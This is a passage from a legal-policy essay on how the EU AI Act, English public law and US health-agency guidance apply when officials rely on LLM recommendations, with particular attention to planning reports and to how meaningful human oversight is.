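Most of these duties depend on whether the system is high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. As adopted in 2024, it doesn't include planning permission. A tool that recommends whether to let a family in Cork build an extension would therefore not normally count as high-risk.

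The list covers some public health systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential services such as healthcare, and those that triage emergency patients. An LLM that assesses which patients qualify for a scarce vaccine is probably covered, but one that recommends declaring an outbreak or training 400 more nurses probably isn't, because it doesn't assess individual people. A supplier may also avoid the duties by showing that its system only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people.

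The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms this date for Annex III.

The GDPR and the AI Act give the most protection when a system assesses an individual. A false outbreak alert could lead officials to close every school in a region without triggering either law's rules on human oversight. The main legal constraints on such decisions come from general public law.

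### The duty to find out enough

In English law, an official must take reasonable steps to get the information she needs before she decides. This duty comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976. A newly elected council had chosen to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. But he hadn't established whether it could select pupils reasonably without their help, so the House of Lords ruled against him.

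Huq argues that when an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, the duty extends to the AI system. An official would need a reasonable basis for thinking that the system is reliable and suits the task. The more she relies on it, the further she would need to inquire. A director of public health who closes schools because of an LLM's alert might have to show that someone had asked how often the system raises false alarms.

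The authority decides how far to inquire, though. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because another check would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is demanding enough for AI, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the present standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on AI, the more central information about its reliability becomes to a rational decision.

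Huq's approach seems workable if the council investigates the model's accuracy instead of leaving it to each planning officer. An officer with ten files to decide can't do it, and it would be wasteful for every officer to try. The council can do it once before it adopts the tool, and again after major updates. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where important inputs came from or how good they are. A council that adopts England's planning tool should therefore ask for its accuracy figures.

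### Whose planning judgement is it?

In planning, the officer must also weigh competing considerations herself. Section 38(6) of the Planning and Compulsory Purchase Act 2004 requires the decision to follow the development plan unless material considerations indicate otherwise. Material considerations are those relevant to planning, such as a neighbour's loss of light. The council judges the proposal against the plan as a whole, as Estates Gazette's summary of *Kverndal v Hounslow London Borough Council* explains, so a proposal can conflict with one policy and still comply overall.

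According to another case summary in Estates Gazette, the decision-maker can give each consideration whatever weight she thinks fit, or none, provided she does so rationally. Two officers could therefore disagree about whether a disabled child's bedroom justifies taking forty minutes of winter sun from next door, and both could be acting lawfully. A court won't decide which of them is right, but it can ask whether each officer exercised her own judgement.

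That question arises when an LLM drafts the planning balance. *The essentials*, from the Local Government Association, lists an analysis of the issues, the planning balance and a recommendation among the minimum contents of an officer's report. England's tool drafts such a report, though the officer can amend or overrule it.

Adopting someone else's weighing of the considerations isn't unlawful in itself. Senior officers approve case officers' reports every day, and committees adopt reports that their members didn't write. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, courts infer that councillors who follow a recommendation accepted its reasoning. Estates Gazette's *R (on the application of Seventeen De Vere Gardens Management Ltd)* applies this principle to officers' reports. Outside influence on a draft report doesn't necessarily make the decision unlawful either. According to DHA Planning,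 a court has accepted that an applicant may see a draft before the committee does, provided officers keep their professional independence.

*H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, a case from 1970, is a better guide to the limit. A company wanted to extract gravel from good farmland. The housing minister had a policy of refusing such requests whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed his refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. He could listen to his colleague and agree with him, but he could not commit himself in advance to agreeing.

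By that reasoning, an officer who reads the file, considers the balance the LLM struck and finds it right has exercised her judgement, even if she doesn't change a word, but an officer who signs without reading anything has not. An unread draft also raises a problem of delegation, because the Local Government Act 1972 lets councils delegate decisions to committees and officers but makes no provision for software. If a senior officer signs a colleague's report unread, at least one officer has weighed the case, but nobody has if an LLM wrote the report. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines* (2026) lists unlawful delegation and fettering of discretion (binding oneself in advance) as open questions about automated decisions.

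The law also complicates the statistical case for deferring to a system. Meehl's work suggests that officers should override a good system only when they know a decisive fact that it lacks. A council could sensibly offer this as guidance. If it became a strict rule, an officer who gave the neighbour's light more weight than the system did would have to set aside a judgement that the law leaves to her. Courts generally accept a policy that guides discretion if the official remains willing to make exceptions, so the guidance would need to allow them.

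A neighbour would find it hard to prove that an officer hadn't exercised her judgement. Officers who grant permission under delegated powers must record the decision and their reasons, as the court held in *R (on the application of Shasha and others) v Westminster City Council* (summarised in Estates Gazette). But an LLM can write fluent reasons for an officer who never opened the drawings. Two added sentences would be better evidence of her judgement, one on what she examined and one on why she agreed with the recommendation on the hardest point. They would also help to meet the ICO's expectation of a record.

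### How courts treat a defective report

In September 2026, the High Court quashed planning permission for 132 flats in Chiswick, west London, because the officers' report misled the committee (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court quashes planning permission for 132-flat scheme over misleading officers’ report*). AI played no part in the case.

Hounslow council refused a scheme for 104 flats and offices on the site in 2023, but a planning inspector allowed it on appeal. The developer then applied to build 132 flats instead. Because the developer could already build the first scheme, the committee had to compare the two. In their report, officers described the first scheme as deficient in ways that the inspector had found acceptable, but didn't tell councillors that they were contradicting him. This made the new scheme look like a replacement for a poor one, when the committee needed to judge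 how far it improved on an acceptable one.

The council argued that councillors knew the site's history and had made a lawful planning judgement. Judge Emma Kelly found that they had proceeded on a false premise. Councillors can read and debate a report carefully and still make an unlawful decision if the report starts from a false premise. An officer reviewing an LLM's draft runs the same risk if she checks its reasoning but not the inspector's decision it describes. England's tool summarises a site's earlier decisions, so it could make the same mistake. It could also help prevent the mistake by flagging when a draft contradicts an inspector's decision, which the people who wrote the Hounslow report failed to do.

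Judges in earlier cases found other defects in reports to councillors. In 2020 a judge quashed permission for 73 homes in Surrey because reports had "seriously and materially" misled councillors (Local Government Lawyer, *Court quashes grant of planning permission for 73 homes*). A year later another judge quashed permission for a 110-unit scheme in Lewisham because the committee hadn't received a conservation officer's advice (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court judge quashes grant of planning permission for 110-unit scheme*).

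Courts don't quash a planning permission for every omission from an officer's report. Officers decide how much detail a report needs, and the case in Estates Gazette shows that silence about an issue doesn't normally prove that anyone ignored it. This makes sense when an officer has read the whole file and left out what seemed minor, but less so when she has read only an LLM's summary. If the summary left out an engineer's warning about a flooded culvert, she couldn't have judged whether the warning was minor. A court that knew how she had worked might be less willing to excuse omissions, though no judge seems to have considered the point.

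There seems to be no English ruling yet on a planning report drafted by AI. The nearest recent case concerns a prosecutor whose record of a decision to continue a prosecution cited a nonexistent court case three times. The *Guardian* reported that an AI search summary may have supplied the citation, but the judgment doesn't mention AI. In October 2026 the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the challenge because the error didn't affect the outcome (EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026)). By analogy, an invented "Policy H7" might not invalidate a permission that the real policies plainly supported, but it would matter much more if the planning balance depended on it.

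The first court challenges may be about AI summaries. The Home Office uses one generative AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search for information about applicants' countries. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, using these tools may breach duties on fairness, data protection and equality. The opinion gives applicants a possible basis for a challenge, though it isn't a court ruling.

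### Overriding can be unlawful too

Rejecting advice also has legal risks. In 2026 the Planning Court quashed a permission that North Devon's committee had granted against its officers' advice, finding that the council had acted irrationally and that there was apparent bias (Irwin Mitchell's *Planning permission overturned for irrational reasoning and apparent bias*). In April a judge quashed permission for a tower block in Whitechapel, which councillors had also approved against advice. The council and developer accepted that the decision was unlawful, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Permission for tower block granted against advice of officers quashed by consent*, which refers to inadequate or unintelligible reasons.

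Those councillors departed from the advice of professional officers, and an LLM's output doesn't have the same standing. An officer who disagrees with it need only give sound reasons for her decision. But an applicant who appeals a refusal could point out that the council's tool had recommended approval, so officers may feel safer agreeing with the tool, as doctors may when they fear a malpractice suit. A council could reduce that pressure by telling its officers and the public that the recommendation is a draft and not professional advice.

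### Five questions for American health agencies

Most of these rules apply once an authority is already using AI. Diane Hoffmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argues that health agencies should first ask whether to use it for a particular decision. Her Petrie-Flom Center article, *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, says that US rules require impact assessments for high-impact uses but assume that the AI will be deployed. AI use rose by 87% at the CDC and 148% at the Food and Drug Administration between the 2024 and 2025 financial years.

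Hoffmann proposes five questions:

1. Whose interests are at stake, and what harm could they suffer?
2. What kind of decision is it, including the procedure it requires and the values it involves?
3. What can the technology do, and how does it fail?
4. What role do people have, and is it consistent with the law on who may decide?
5. What other legal limits apply, such as civil rights and due process?

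If the agency concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks for a high-impact decision, it should ask the public to comment on its assessment.

Suppose a state wants an LLM to recommend who gets a scarce antibody treatment. The second question would show that the choice is partly about values, such as whether to favour the sickest patients or those most likely to recover. In Hoffmann's example, some states gave priority by race or sex during the COVID-19 pandemic, using simple published formulas that people could challenge in court. An LLM might give weight to the same characteristics without any written rule for people to challenge.

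The questions are less helpful on how to weigh the answers. Hoffmann asks whether efficiency is worth errors that harm or kill people, but people working without AI also make fatal errors, including by deciding too slowly. Some of her strongest examples involve older software. In 2023, programming mistakes, bad data and poor oversight led states to wrongly remove hundreds of thousands of people from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Those systems followed fixed rules, so choosing simpler technology does not guarantee safety. An agency needs to compare the LLM with the process it would use instead.

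It also needs reliable error rates, which can be hard to find. Patients are suing the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an AI program with a 90% error rate to deny care. That figure is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. If ten of 1,000 patients denied care appeal and nine win, the error rate among all 1,000 could be under 1% or very high, depending on how many of the other 990 denials were wrong. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the defendants to disclose the program's error rates. Plaintiffs can sometimes obtain such figures through a lawsuit, but a public agency ought to have them before it starts using a program.

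### Do oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable because officials can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, blame falls on that person instead of on those who chose the system.

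Much of the experimental evidence on deference supports his first point, as do the trials with doctors. His second point is plausible for planning. The president of the architects' institute supported England's tool on condition that people oversee it. If officers catch few of its errors, the president and others will have based their support on a weak safeguard.

But people can sometimes oversee a system well. The American child welfare staff described earlier were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Poor oversight also does less harm when the system is accurate, and a department might make more mistakes if it rejected an accurate LLM because its officers couldn't supervise it perfectly. Green's argument is strongest against using oversight instead of finding out whether the system works.

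Green proposes that agencies show evidence, before adopting a system, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case for the system. This would let others test a promise of human review. Many current commitments do not allow such a test. *Humans in the Lead*, from LOTI, the technology and innovation office that serves London's councils, says that a person must always be able to control the process and explain it to residents. That is a good principle, but a council could adopt it without ever measuring how many errors its officers catch.

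Regulators can check whether such promises are kept. For *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO examined employers that used automated tools to score job applicants. Most said that managers made the decisions, but the ICO often found signs that managers concentrated on high scorers and were unlikely to review the rest. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every score but only glanced at candidates marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

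The ICO's test partly answers an objection from EPIC, an American privacy organisation, which fears a loophole for people who simply act on a system's conclusion. Under the test, the presence of such a person isn't enough, but such people are hard to detect. The ICO's five criteria also concern only how a person takes part, so an officer could satisfy them all and still make more recommendations worse than better. Responsibility for checking is also scattered. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates its regulation (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

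A duty to produce evidence could also support ending human review of some decisions, a result that supporters of human oversight don't expect. Suppose a council tests its officers with deliberately flawed drafts and finds that their review improves decisions on listed buildings but makes those on plain rear extensions slightly worse. The evidence would favour replacing individual review of these extensions with audits and an easy way for neighbours to get a human decision. Data protection law might permit this, but Parliament would probably have to change the law on delegation first, because only a councillors' committee or an officer can currently make the council's decision.
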